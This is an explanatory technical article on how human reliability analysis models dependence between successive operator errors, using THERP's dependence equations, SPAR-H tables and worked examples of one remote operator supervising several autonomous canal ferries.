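# Human error dependence between successive tasks when one operator supervises many autonomous systems

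## Human reliability analysis and the work of a remote operator

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a group of methods for finding the errors that people could make in a technical system and estimating the probability of each. Engineers developed most of these methods for the control rooms of nuclear power plants. Researchers now also apply them to control rooms where a remote operator monitors, advises or controls several autonomous vehicles or vessels. HRA has to account for dependence, which means that the probability of failing one task changes with the outcome of another.

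Suppose an operator supervises three small passenger ferries that cross a city canal without crews. One ferry sends an alert because two boats are on a collision course with it and its automation can avoid only one. The operator is looking at the camera view of another ferry and does not respond in time. Shortly afterwards, a second ferry sends an alert. The operator may be more likely to miss this alert than if the first had gone well, because they may still be working out what happened to the first ferry, and whatever caused the first miss, such as tiredness or a cluttered screen, is probably still present. The first miss could also make the operator pay closer attention. An analyst who estimates the risk of the whole fleet has to make some assumption about how the first miss affects the second, even if only that the two are unrelated.

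The case is hypothetical, but its set-up follows an experiment by Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), reported in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. The 32 participants, half of them licensed navigators and half regular video game players, supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, an autonomous ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built for a 100-metre canal crossing in Trondheim. They supervised either one ferry or three, and had either 20 or 60 seconds between the appearance of the hazard and the collision.

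*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on observations and interviews involving 44 maritime professionals on Nordic ferries and in shore centres. Experienced mariners among them described a "carryover effect", in which an operator unintentionally applies assumptions about one vessel to the next. Trouble with a first alert could plausibly impair the handling of a second in this way, but the mariners were giving their opinion about a latent risk, and the study did not count how often it happens.

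### The steps of an analysis

An HRA begins with a task analysis, which breaks the operator's work into pieces small enough to examine for errors. For the ferry, Cheng and colleagues divided the work into seven basic tasks: monitoring the screens, detecting possible dangers, hearing or seeing an alarm, pressing the button that takes control, assessing the risk of collision, choosing a strategy and steering with the joystick. They then identified an error for each task, such as not pressing the button in time.

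Some of these errors enter the system's risk model as separate events, called human failure events. "The operator does not take control in time" could be one. It may cover several of the smaller errors, since an operator who never saw the alarm and one who misjudged the distance both press the button too late. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* derives its human failure events in this way, from a hierarchical analysis of what operators on shore would have to do. Analysts differ a good deal in how finely they divide the work. Among the earlier studies of autonomous ships that Cheng and colleagues tabulate, one has 22 human errors and another 190. The choice matters for dependence because a finer division produces more pairs of neighbouring tasks whose outcomes could be connected.

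The next step is to assign each event a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at the task when it has to be done. If operators mishandle 10 out of 100 alerts of a certain kind, the estimated HEP is 0.1. For each combination of conditions, Cheng and colleagues estimated the probability of a given result by dividing the number of trials with that result by the total number of trials under those conditions. With 32 participants, there are few trials in each combination, so the estimates are rough. Most analysts lack even this much data and rely on published tables or expert judgement.

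A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition that raises or lowers an HEP, such as available time, stress, training or the quality of the interface. In *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) argue that PSFs help an analyst identify why an operator can fail, and so avoid putting all of the blame on the individual. Many methods use PSFs as multipliers. As an illustration, if a task has an HEP of 0.01 under ordinary conditions and a severe shortage of time multiplies it by 10, the HEP becomes 0.1. Other methods, including the one Cheng and colleagues use, connect PSFs to errors through a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. PSFs describe the conditions under which someone does a task, not whether the previous task went well, so an analyst who has set every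 PSF correctly may still need to adjust the HEP of a second alert because the operator missed the first.

Analysts then put the HEPs into a model of the whole system. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a boat on a collision course, and branches at each later point where something can succeed or fail. Cheng and colleagues' similar diagram for the ferry runs from the appearance of the boats through detection, the switch to manual control and the manoeuvre, and each path ends in a collision, a near miss or safety. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and joins those failures with logic gates. An AND gate means that the harm occurs only if all of the failures occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

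- AND gate: a ferry collides only if its automation cannot avoid a boat and the operator misses the alert.
  With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of a collision is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- OR gate: the fleet suffers harm if the operator misses the alert from ferry A or the alert from ferry B.
  With an HEP of 0.1 for each alert, the probability of harm is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19.

Both calculations assume that the failures are independent, which can underestimate the probability at an AND gate with two human errors under it. For example, if harm occurs only when the operator misses both alerts, and the misses are independent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If missing the first alert raises the HEP of the second to 0.5, while the HEP of the first and all PSFs stay the same, the probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times as high.

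### What the remote operator does

Much of a remote operator's work is monitoring. Man and Persson describe ferry crossings of 10 to 30 minutes along predictable routes, with long quiet periods between interventions. Operators of road vehicles have a similar mix of tasks. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) lists monitoring, releasing and deactivating vehicles, indirect and direct control, coordination, and communication. Some schemes divide these tasks between a dispatcher, who monitors the fleet, and an operator, who handles interventions.

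Interventions in road traffic come in two main forms, which the engineering standard SAE J3016 separates. In remote assistance, the operator provides information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the operator performs part or all of the driving in real time, including steering and acceleration. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, give examples that fit the first description. Operators of a shuttle in Bryan, Texas, authorised a restart after the vehicle had stopped for a pedestrian or an object, and under a Nissan scheme operators drew a path around an obstacle for the vehicle to follow. (Confusingly, Mutzenich and colleagues call this "remote management" and use "remote assistance" for things like customer service and breakdown calls.)

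An operator who answers a vehicle's question may soon be free to handle a second alert. Remote driving ties the operator to one vehicle, and Grabbe and colleagues hold that it requires one operator per vehicle. Someone else must watch the other vehicles in the meantime. Otherwise, the operator may miss a second alert because they are busy driving the first vehicle, even if that intervention is going well.

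Control can also pass to the operator in two ways, which *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) calls "handover" and "takeover". In a handover, the automation detects a critical event and gives up control. In a takeover, the operator detects the event and takes control. There may be no alert before a takeover, because the automation has failed without detecting its failure, so the operator has to find the hazard by watching. Cheng and colleagues point out that the human error is the same in both cases, a failure to take control, but the mechanism behind it differs. An operator who fails at a handover has missed an alert, while one who fails at a takeover has missed the event itself, perhaps after a long uneventful period or because of overconfidence in the automation.

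The ferry experiment included both situations, with the warning on in some trials and off in others. However, the researchers made sure participants could see and hear the warning, required them to keep monitoring the screens, and assumed success on both tasks. The results therefore cover operators who reacted too late or manoeuvred badly, but do not give an HEP for an operator who never notices the alert, as happens with the first ferry in the case above.

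After noticing a problem, the operator must still work out what is happening. A driver inside a car has been following the road, at least to some degree, but a remote operator often arrives in a scene with no knowledge of what came before. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle's request specified the cause of the problem, and 162 seconds on average when it did not. Those vehicles were driving over rough terrain, so the figures do not transfer directly to a canal, but both are longer than the shorter of the two time limits in the ferry experiment.

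### Nuclear methods in a new control room

An HEP from a nuclear handbook reflects the tasks, displays, procedures and training of nuclear work, and Ramos and colleagues caution that neither the actions nor the PSFs of a nuclear control room necessarily carry over to other industries. The remote operator's role makes the transfer harder. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the operator alternates between supervising a system that can complete its task alone and controlling it by hand, and existing HRA methods do not account for this switching. Successive tasks also differ in a way that matters for dependence. In a nuclear accident they usually concern the same plant in the same emergency, whereas successive alerts from a fleet may concern different vehicles in different places and have little in common except the operator.

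Analysts still borrow human error probabilities (HEPs) from the nuclear industry, for lack of better ones. Grabbe and colleagues take HEPs of 0.01 to 0.3 from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for interventions in which an operator manoeuvres a vehicle or chooses between trajectories. In their example, a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes 5 minutes to resolve and the operator fails about once an hour, which is roughly equivalent to an HEP of 0.3. The combined system would fail every 14 minutes on average. The calculation uses a constant rate of operator failure, so one failure cannot make the next more likely. Grabbe and colleagues recognise that this is a simplification, and expect human error to depend on time pressure and to become more probable when a problem persists or recurs.

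*Review of human error assessment methods*, a conference paper by de Abreu, Martins and colleagues (2023), is the most direct attempt to assess the older methods for this new setting. It compares five methods. TESEO multiplies five numbers, for the activity, the time available, the operator's characteristics, the operator's emotional state and the ergonomics of the workplace. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the method in the 1983 handbook, and most later methods use its five levels of dependence. HEART starts from a generic type of task and multiplies its human error probability by the effects of "error-producing conditions". CREAM assigns errors to the cognitive functions of observation, interpretation, planning and execution. SPAR-H, a simplified method published for the US nuclear regulator, separates diagnosis from action and applies eight performance shaping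 factors.

De Abreu and colleagues checked whether each method came from a domain similar to autonomous shipping, accounted for uncertainty, and addressed four problems that Ramos and colleagues had identified for operators on shore. The problems are information overload (receiving more information than one can process), loss of situation awareness (no longer knowing what is happening or what it implies), loss of skill through disuse, and boredom from a lack of stimulation.

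| Method | Information overload | Situation awareness | Skill loss | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESEO | Not found | Not found | Indirect | Not found |
| THERP | Discussed, not quantified | Discussed, not quantified | Discussed, not quantified | Discussed, not quantified |
| HEART | Quantified | Partly quantified | Quantified | Quantified |
| CREAM | Quantified | Not found | Quantified indirectly | Not found |
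| SPAR-H | Quantified indirectly | Not found | Quantified indirectly | Not found |

HEART does best here. Its error-producing conditions include operator overload, particularly from simultaneous information, and prolonged inactivity. Its largest multiplier is for unfamiliarity with an important situation that occurs rarely, such as an emergency on a mostly autonomous ferry. It covers situation awareness only as a mismatch between perceived and real risk. CREAM accounts for overload through the number of goals a person pursues at once, which suits an operator watching several vessels. De Abreu and colleagues conclude that HEART could be a starting point for a maritime method, but that any such method needs validation against empirical data, probably from simulators.

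The entries in the table involve some judgement. For SPAR-H, de Abreu and colleagues place information overload under the PSF for complexity and find that the method does not address boredom. Ramos and colleagues had earlier placed overload under stress, and linked boredom to stress and fitness for duty. Ramos is an author of both papers. Two analysts of the same remote control room could therefore adjust different PSFs for the same flood of alarms, and an analyst who adjusted both would count its effect twice.

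Dependence between tasks was not one of the review's criteria. De Abreu and colleagues mention it only in the discussion, where they say that Bayesian networks can improve the treatment of dependencies and that the nuclear community leads in assessing them. HEART's good result therefore concerns the conditions under which an operator answers an alert. It is not evidence that HEART, or any of the other four methods, gives the right HEP for the second ferry once the operator has missed the first.

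## What dependence between two tasks means and how THERP calculates it

Once the operator has missed the alert from the first ferry, the HEP for the second is a conditional probability. If A is a miss on the first alert and B is a miss on the second, then P(B) is the probability of missing the second alert over all cases. P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is the probability of missing the second alert when the operator has already missed the first. For example, an operator receives 1,000 pairs of alerts and misses the first alert in 100 of them. The operator misses the second alert in 30 of those 100 pairs and in 70 of the other 900. P(B) is then 100/1,000, or 0.1, while P(B|A) is 30/100, or 0.3.

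*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines two events as independent if the conditional probability of one is the same whether or not the other has occurred, and as dependent otherwise. The 1980 text is a draft of the THERP handbook and covers dependence in chapter 7, which became chapter 10 in the final 1983 edition.

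Dependence is positive when P(B|A) is greater than P(B), as in the example, and negative when it is smaller. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) illustrates negative dependence with an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the next. Swain and Guttmann accept that people often take extra care after a mistake and that success can lead to overconfidence. But they model only positive dependence, because they argue that people in nuclear plants usually cooperate and that negative cases are relatively rare. Cooperation makes rivalry between colleagues unlikely, but it doesn't affect whether a lone operator concentrates harder after a miss. Still, leaving out negative dependence has a limited effect when errors are rare, because negative dependence can lower an HEP of 0.01 only to 0, while positive dependence can raise it to 1.

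### Direct and indirect dependence

Direct dependence exists when the outcome of the first task itself changes performance on the second. For example, a failure may make the next task harder or cause extreme anxiety. It may also set off a sound that makes the person more careful, in which case the dependence is negative. Indirect dependence arises when the same conditions affect both tasks, such as high stress, low skill or a fixed expectation of what the displays will show. (The 1980 draft uses the term "common cause" for this type.)

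Indirect dependence can show up in the figures even if the first outcome has no effect at all on the second. In an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's draft, the statistician R. G. Easterling expresses both types in one formula, which averages over the possible conditions C:

P(A and B) = Σ P(C) × P(A|C) × P(B|A, C)

Suppose an operator is rested on 90% of shifts, with an HEP of 0.005 for every alert, and tired on the other 10%, with an HEP of 0.055. The overall HEP is 0.01. If the outcomes of two alerts are independent within any one shift, the probability of missing both is 0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.055² = 0.000325. This is more than three times the 0.0001 that overall independence would give, and P(B|A) is 0.0325. The first miss is evidence that the operator is probably tired, but it does not itself make the second miss more likely. An analyst who already knows that the operator is tired would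 use 0.055 for both alerts and make no adjustment for dependence.

Swain and Guttmann do not find the distinction very useful in practice. A burst pipe can damage the pipe beside it, but a person's error usually affects their next task only through how they react to knowing they made it, so in one sense almost all human dependence has a common cause. Swain and Guttmann represent shared conditions through PSFs, then choose a single level of dependence to cover the rest. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, also adjust the HEPs for PSFs first and then for dependence. This is convenient, but an analyst can easily count tiredness twice, once in k and again in the level of dependence.

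Easterling distinguishes between people who know about the first failure before starting the second task and people who don't. This distinction seems more useful for remote operators than Swain and Guttmann's remarks suggest. An operator who never noticed the first ferry's alert cannot be anxious about missing it, but the cluttered screen that hid it may well hide the next alert too.

### The five levels and their equations

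Dependence can have any strength, but Swain and Guttmann simplify it to five levels. For each level, an equation converts the basic HEP of the second task, k, into its conditional HEP after a failure on the first. The basic HEP is the probability of error on the task considered in isolation. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equations from the 1983 edition. The last two columns below apply them to two tasks, each with a basic HEP of 0.01.

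| Level of dependence | Conditional HEP | Degree of dependence, a | Conditional HEP when k = 0.01 | Probability that both tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 1/20 | 0.0595 | 0.000595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 1/7 | 0.151 | 0.00151 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.00505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At the low level, for instance, the conditional HEP is (1 + 0.19)/20 = 0.0595. Multiplying it by the first task's HEP, 0.01, gives a probability of 0.000595 that both tasks fail, about six times the probability for independent tasks. At the high level, the probability that both fail is about 50 times that for independent tasks.

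All five equations have the same form. The one for low dependence is equal to 1/20 + (19/20)k, and the others split up in the same way, so that in general:

conditional HEP = a + (1 − a)k

Yang and Park write this formula with a as a percentage and describe it as a weighted average of k and 1. It can be pictured as the first failure carrying over to the second task in a fraction a of cases, while in the rest the second task goes as it would have gone on its own. The formula also works for degrees of dependence between the five levels. In the earlier example of two ferries, missing the first alert raised the HEP for the second from 0.1 to 0.5. The degree of dependence was therefore (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.44, a little below the high level.

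### After a success

Swain and Guttmann give a matching set of equations for a second task that follows a success. They have the same form, with the basic probability of success, 1 − k, in place of k:

| Level of dependence | Probability of success after a success | HEP after a success, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 − k | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19(1 − k))/20 | 0.0095 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6(1 − k))/7 | 0.00857 |
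| High | (1 + (1 − k))/2 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 |

The HEP after a success is therefore (1 − a)k, which is lower than k at every level above zero. If both tasks have the same k, the rise after a failure and the fall after a success cancel out exactly. Take 20,000 pairs of alerts with k = 0.01 and high dependence. The operator misses the first alert in 200 pairs, and in 101 of those misses the second as well. In the 19,800 pairs that began with a success, the operator misses the second alert 99 times. That makes 200 misses of the second alert in all, the same as for the first. In symbols:

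k[a + (1 − a)k] + (1 − k)(1 − a)k = k

The degree of dependence, a, is also the correlation between the two outcomes. If a miss counts as 1 and a success as 0, each outcome has a variance of k(1 − k). The covariance is the probability that both tasks fail minus k², which equals a × k(1 − k). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a. Equivalently, a is the difference between the HEP after a failure and the HEP after a success. At the high level, this is 0.505 − 0.005 = 0.5.

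Under the full model, an operator with dependent errors makes no more errors than one with independent errors, but the errors come in clusters. If an analyst applies the failure equation but leaves the HEP at k after a success, the overall HEP of the second task rises above k. With k = 0.01 and high dependence, it rises to about 0.015.

Whether clustering is harmful depends on how the errors combine. Dependence makes an accident more likely if it requires both misses (an AND gate) and less likely if either miss is enough (an OR gate). With k = 0.01, the probability of at least one miss falls from 0.0199 under independence to 0.01495 under high dependence. Swain and Guttmann give the example of three valves that someone has to reset after maintenance. The system works only if the third valve and at least one of the other two work. With an HEP of 0.01 for each valve, moving from zero to high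 dependence raises the probability of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. If the third valve's HEP is 0.05 instead, the same change lowers the probability of failure from 0.051 to 0.038. Swain and Guttmann know of no convenient way to predict whether dependence will matter much, and advise analysts to calculate its effect each time.

### Where the five values came from

Zero and complete dependence follow from their definitions, but Swain and Guttmann had to choose the three levels in between. In earlier work, including the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they had used geometric means. For moderate dependence, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that both tasks fail under zero and complete dependence. For the handbook they considered a logarithmic scale, which gives the same moderate value, and a linear scale that divides the distance from k to 1 into quarters. With k = 0.01,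 the conditional HEPs would be:

| Scale | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Linear, in quarters | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Adopted in the handbook | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

They rejected the logarithmic scale because it made double failures too improbable. At low dependence, two tasks with basic HEPs of 0.003 would both fail with a probability of about 0.00004, and they thought analysts would often underestimate human error as a result. They objected to the linear scale because the step from zero to low dependence was much too large. With k = 0.01, the probability of a double failure would jump from 0.0001 to about 0.0026. They settled on points roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from k to 1.

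In both cases they judged which answers looked believable for nuclear work. They called the chosen points "interim values" and doubted that anyone would ever fully satisfy both the statistics and the psychology. Yang and Park say that the values had no documented technical basis, that the handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available, and that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades. The first point is slightly too strong, since the 1980 draft does explain the reasoning, but it doesn't include any count of how often people fail a second task after failing a first. Yang and Park are among those now trying to estimate a from simulator data.

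Swain and Guttmann also told analysts to use data instead of the model wherever data were available, and in one example they used a direct judgement instead. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly, with a probability of 0.01, and then uses it to check three instruments. The first appears to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second appears to need the same adjustment, 90% of technicians should become suspicious and find the mistake. The other 10% will adjust the second and third as well. The probability of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. None of the five levels describes the step at the second instrument well, because it depends on how clearly the repeated pattern reveals the mistake. Similarly, an operator supervising a fleet could come to doubt how they handled an odd alert from one vessel when a second vessel raises the same alert.

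### Why low dependence matters so much when k is small

As k approaches zero, the conditional HEP approaches a. At low dependence, it never falls below 0.05, however easy the second task is. Low dependence therefore increases small HEPs by a larger factor. When k is 0.1, the conditional HEP is 0.145, or 1.45 times k. When k is 0.001, it is 0.051, about 51 times k, and when k is 0.0001, it is about 500 times k. Swain and Guttmann suggest using 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 directly for low, moderate and high dependence whenever k is 0.01 or less, since the exact value of k then makes little difference.

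They regarded this as an advantage. If two tasks each have a basic HEP of 0.003, independence implies that a person will fail both about 9 times in a million, which they called "unbelievably low" for most human actions. Low dependence raises this to about 150 in a million. Here the equation partly guards against overconfidence in small HEPs, whether or not one task really affects the other.

A drawback of the safeguard is that the analysis gives almost no credit for making the second task easier. Suppose a better display reduces the basic HEP of the second alert from 0.001 to 0.0001. At low dependence, the conditional HEP falls from 0.051 to 0.050, and the analyst can credit the improvement only by arguing for zero dependence. This matters less with the larger HEPs that Grabbe and colleagues borrowed for remote driving. With a basic HEP of k = 0.3, low dependence gives a conditional HEP of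 0.335 and high dependence gives 0.65, so the basic HEP still accounts for much of the result.

### The limits set by probability theory

Herberger and Boring object that THERP's "complete" dependence can exceed the strongest dependence that the laws of probability allow. Two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so when B is rarer than A, P(B|A) cannot exceed P(B)/P(A). In their example, P(A) is 0.7 and P(B) is 0.04, so the maximum of P(B|A) is 0.04/0.7, or 0.057. THERP gives 1 for complete dependence and 0.088 even for low dependence, both above that maximum. The minimum is 0, because the two events need not overlap.

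The THERP equations they print mistakenly include an extra factor of P(A). As a result, they compare THERP probabilities that both events occur, from 0.028 to 0.7, with a conditional range of 0 to 0.057. Without that factor, THERP's range is 0.04 to 1 and the conflict is wider. They also argue that the equations are incompatible with Bayes' law, under which P(A) × P(B|A) must equal P(B) × P(A|B). This conclusion still holds after the correction. If an analyst uses the THERP equation for both conditional probabilities, the two products differ by a × (P(A) − P(B)), so they are equal only when the tasks have equal HEPs or the dependence is zero. However, Swain and Guttmann apply the equation only forwards in time, from the first task to the second.

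One of Swain and Guttmann's examples raises the same difficulty. It assumes high dependence between a first task with an HEP of 0.01 and a second with an HEP of 0.001. The conditional HEP of the second task is then 0.5005, and the probability of failing both tasks is 0.005. Reversing the order of the tasks reduces that probability to 0.0005. The first result looks impossible, because a person cannot fail both tasks five times as often as they fail the second.

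The contradiction disappears if 0.001 is a basic HEP, as Swain and Guttmann define it, and not the overall probability P(B). With k₁ for the first task and k₂ for the second, the failure and success equations together give:

overall HEP of the second task = a × k₁ + (1 − a) × k₂

In the example this is 0.0055, which is above 0.005, so the calculation breaks no law of probability. The easy second task has become more error-prone because it follows a harder one. Herberger and Boring's criticism does apply if the analyst takes 0.001 from records of what operators did, which already include errors that followed earlier errors. The conditional HEP could then be no higher than 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. For this reason, Yang and Park took k from SPAR-H instead of their own trials.

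Herberger and Boring instead place the levels between independence and the true maximum of the conditional probability. Their high level is halfway to the maximum, their intermediate level a quarter of the way and their low level an eighth. With P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.04, the conditional probabilities are 0.049, 0.044 and 0.042. The same steps towards the minimum give three levels of negative dependence, which THERP lacks. These fractions are also conventions, supported by no more data than the handbook's. For two alerts with equal HEPs, the maximum is 1 and the objection to complete dependence no longer applies. The low level would then have a degree of dependence of 1/8, two and a half times THERP's. The objection matters most when a difficult alert comes before an easy one, for instance when an operator has to steer one ferry out of danger and then only approve a restart for another.

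## How analysts choose a level of dependence, and what the rules say about a shared desk

An analyst has to choose a level of dependence before using THERP's equations, and that choice can matter more than the basic HEP. If the basic HEP for the second ferry's alert is 0.1, the conditional HEP is 0.145 at low dependence, 0.229 at moderate, 0.55 at high and 1 at complete. Kim, Kim and Park (2022), in *Procedure Progression Similarity, an Aspect of Dependence between Human Failure Events*, compare six methods and find that most of them keep THERP's equations. The methods differ mainly in how the analyst arrives at a level.

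### THERP's guidelines and SPAR-H's table

Under THERP, analysts consider five things: whether the same people do both tasks, how close the tasks are in time, how close they are in space, how they are related in function, and stress. No formula combines the five. Analysts compare their case with descriptions and examples of each level, which Hamza (2024), in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, summarises roughly as follows:

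- Zero: one task has no effect on the other. This is uncommon, but may hold when someone scans the displays at widely spaced times.
- Low: the default when the analyst cannot be sure of zero. New crewmates who do not yet trust each other's work are an example.
- Moderate: there is an obvious relationship between the tasks, as when a shift supervisor and the operators work together in normal conditions.
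- High: one task has a substantial effect on the other. An operator who checks a supervisor's work may hesitate to question it.
- Complete: failure on the first task guarantees failure on the second, as when a person skips a step on which all the later steps rely.

Several of these examples concern two people, so they are little help with one operator and two ferries. An analyst could defend low dependence because the ferries are separate, moderate dependence because one person answers both alerts from one screen, or high dependence if the first miss badly shook that person. Hamza blames the lack of clear guidance in THERP for the inconsistent rules in later methods.

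SPAR-H replaces the descriptions with four questions. Does the same crew do both tasks? Are the tasks close together in time? Are they in the same location? Are there additional cues, meaning new signals or information that could prompt the crew to think again? The SPAR-H manual, which Gertman and colleagues published in 2005, gives a level for every combination of answers:

| Crew | Time | Location | No additional cues | Additional cues |
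|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Complete | Complete |
| Same | Close | Different | High | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | High | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | Moderate | Low |
| Different | Close | Either | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Either | Low | Low |

No combination in the table leads to zero dependence, so the analyst has to decide first whether dependence exists and use the table only if it does. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, think analysts often skip this decision. They want analysts to have a "compelling reason" for believing that one task affects another before looking up a level, and they allow analysts to depart from the table if they can justify it. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, another paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the premise that analysts should not expect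 to apply dependence often.

A note beside the table requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly explain that this rule concerns people who check each other's work. It came from THERP, where it covers attempts to recover from an error within a single human failure event. In SPAR-H, it applies only if the second, third or fourth person is standing over the operator's shoulder as a checker and their relationship makes a shared error likely, for example because they trust each other. Even then, the analyst can choose a lower level and document the reason. When four ferries send alerts one after another, the rule gives no reason to raise the level for the third or fourth, because the ferries are not checking the operator's work.

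### Two alerts, 30 seconds apart

Suppose the operator misses an alert from ferry A, and ferry B sends an alert 30 seconds later. The crew is the same because it is one person, and the alerts are close in time by any reasonable definition. *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues, 2022) counts a gap of a few seconds to a few minutes as close. In Depend-HRA, another method that Hamza reviews, the shortest category is less than five minutes.

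The other two questions have no clear answer. The location could be the operator's desk or the vehicle, and the alarm from ferry B may or may not be an additional cue. The next table gives the level of dependence for each reading and the conditional HEP for ferry B, assuming a basic HEP of 0.1. The last column shows the result if the second alert comes an hour later and the analyst treats that as "not close".

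| Reading | 30 seconds apart | One hour apart |
|---|---|---|
| Location is the desk, no additional cue | Complete, 1 | High, 0.55 |
| Location is the desk, new alarm is a cue | Complete, 1 | Moderate, 0.229 |
| Location is the vehicle, no additional cue | High, 0.55 | Moderate, 0.229 |
| Location is the vehicle, new alarm is a cue | High, 0.55 | Low, 0.145 |

If the analyst treats the desk as the location, an operator who misses the first alert is certain to miss the second. The probability of missing both is then 0.1, ten times what it would be if the alerts were independent. If the analyst treats the vehicle as the location, that probability is 0.055. Certain failure is hard to believe here, because it means no operator who misses one alert ever catches another 30 seconds later.

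In a nuclear plant, analysts can usually tell whether two tasks share a location, since one may be in the control room and the other at a valve several floors below. Whaley and Kelly include location because going somewhere else can bring new information and interrupt a mistaken line of thought. Switching to the cameras on ferry B has some of this effect because the operator sees different water and different boats, but the screen, alarm panel and window glare stay the same. An analyst who thinks the operator missed the first alert because of the display should probably treat the desk as the location. If the operator misunderstood what was happening around ferry A, it makes more sense to treat the vehicle as the location.

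When the alerts are 30 seconds apart, it makes no difference whether the new alarm is an additional cue, because the table doesn't use cues when the same crew acts twice in quick succession. This is odd, given that Whaley and Kelly list alarms among the things that can break dependence. It does matter when the alerts are further apart. If an alert counts as an additional cue simply because it signals its own task, an analyst could never answer "no additional cues" for a second alert, and half of the table would never apply to remote supervision. A stricter reading would count only information beyond the usual alarm, such as a call from a passenger on ferry B. I would favour the stricter reading if the operator missed the first alarm because they no longer trusted alarms, since another alarm of the same kind would then change little.

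When two ferries have the same fault, their alerts may amount to a single task. Whaley and Kelly quote a test from the HRA specialist Anthony Spurgin, under which actions are connected if they stem from the same diagnosis or if a procedure couples them. If a software update makes both ferries misread reflections on the water, and the operator dismisses the first alert as a harmless sensor glitch, the operator will probably dismiss the second for the same reason. The analyst could model this as one human failure event, "misdiagnoses the sensor fault", that affects both ferries. This gives the same result as complete dependence, and the analyst does not have to decide what "location" means.

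Kim and colleagues offer a way to handle cases in between. They split each HEP into a part that both tasks share and a part that they do not, then treat the shared part as completely dependent and the rest as independent:

P(both fail) = P(shared part fails) + P(rest of A fails) × P(rest of B fails)

For example, if 0.06 of each ferry's HEP of 0.1 comes from diagnosing the common fault and 0.04 from steering, the probability of missing both is 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0616. The conditional HEP for ferry B is then 0.616, a little above the high level. If the ferries have unrelated faults and nothing is shared, the formula treats the errors as independent. The split between diagnosis and steering is hard to estimate. Kim and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily to illustrate the method, and nobody can work out the split from a record that shows only whether the operator handled each alert.

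### Other screening rules

Ahn and colleagues, who include researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, use five yes-or-no questions to screen pairs of human failure events:

| Element | Question | Ferries A and B, 30 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Does the same crew do both? | Yes |
| Cognitive | Do both have the same cues? | No, unless one fault triggers both alerts |
| Cue demand | Are both cues in the same procedure steps? | Yes, if one checklist step covers both alerts |
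| Timing | Is the gap a few seconds to a few minutes? | Yes |
| Location | Are both in the same place? | Yes for the desk, no for the vehicle |

For a lone operator at a fixed desk, the screening excludes almost nothing. Two "yes" answers are enough for the analyst to assume dependence, and for tasks close together in time, the answers on crew and timing are both "yes". If the desk counts as the location, the answers on crew and location are both "yes" however long the gap. An alert at the start of a shift and another seven hours later would therefore be treated as dependent. Ahn and colleagues also assume dependence when information is missing, to keep the estimate cautious.

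Passing it leads Ahn and colleagues to calculate how stress and fatigue change over time and adjust the HEP accordingly, rather than to assign one of THERP's five levels. In their worked example, stress from an action takes three hours to disappear after the action ends. They also allow a successful action to make a later failure more likely, which THERP's equations do not.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach in IDHEAS-G, a general method published in 2021, whose dependency model examines how the first failure changes the context of later actions. According to Hamza, in IDHEAS-ECA, the version for analysing particular events, complete dependence requires that both tasks use the same procedure, that the first error probably came from a problem with that procedure, and that there is no opportunity to recover between the tasks. A shared desk alone could not meet these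 conditions, but a misleading checklist for collision alerts used on two ferries could.

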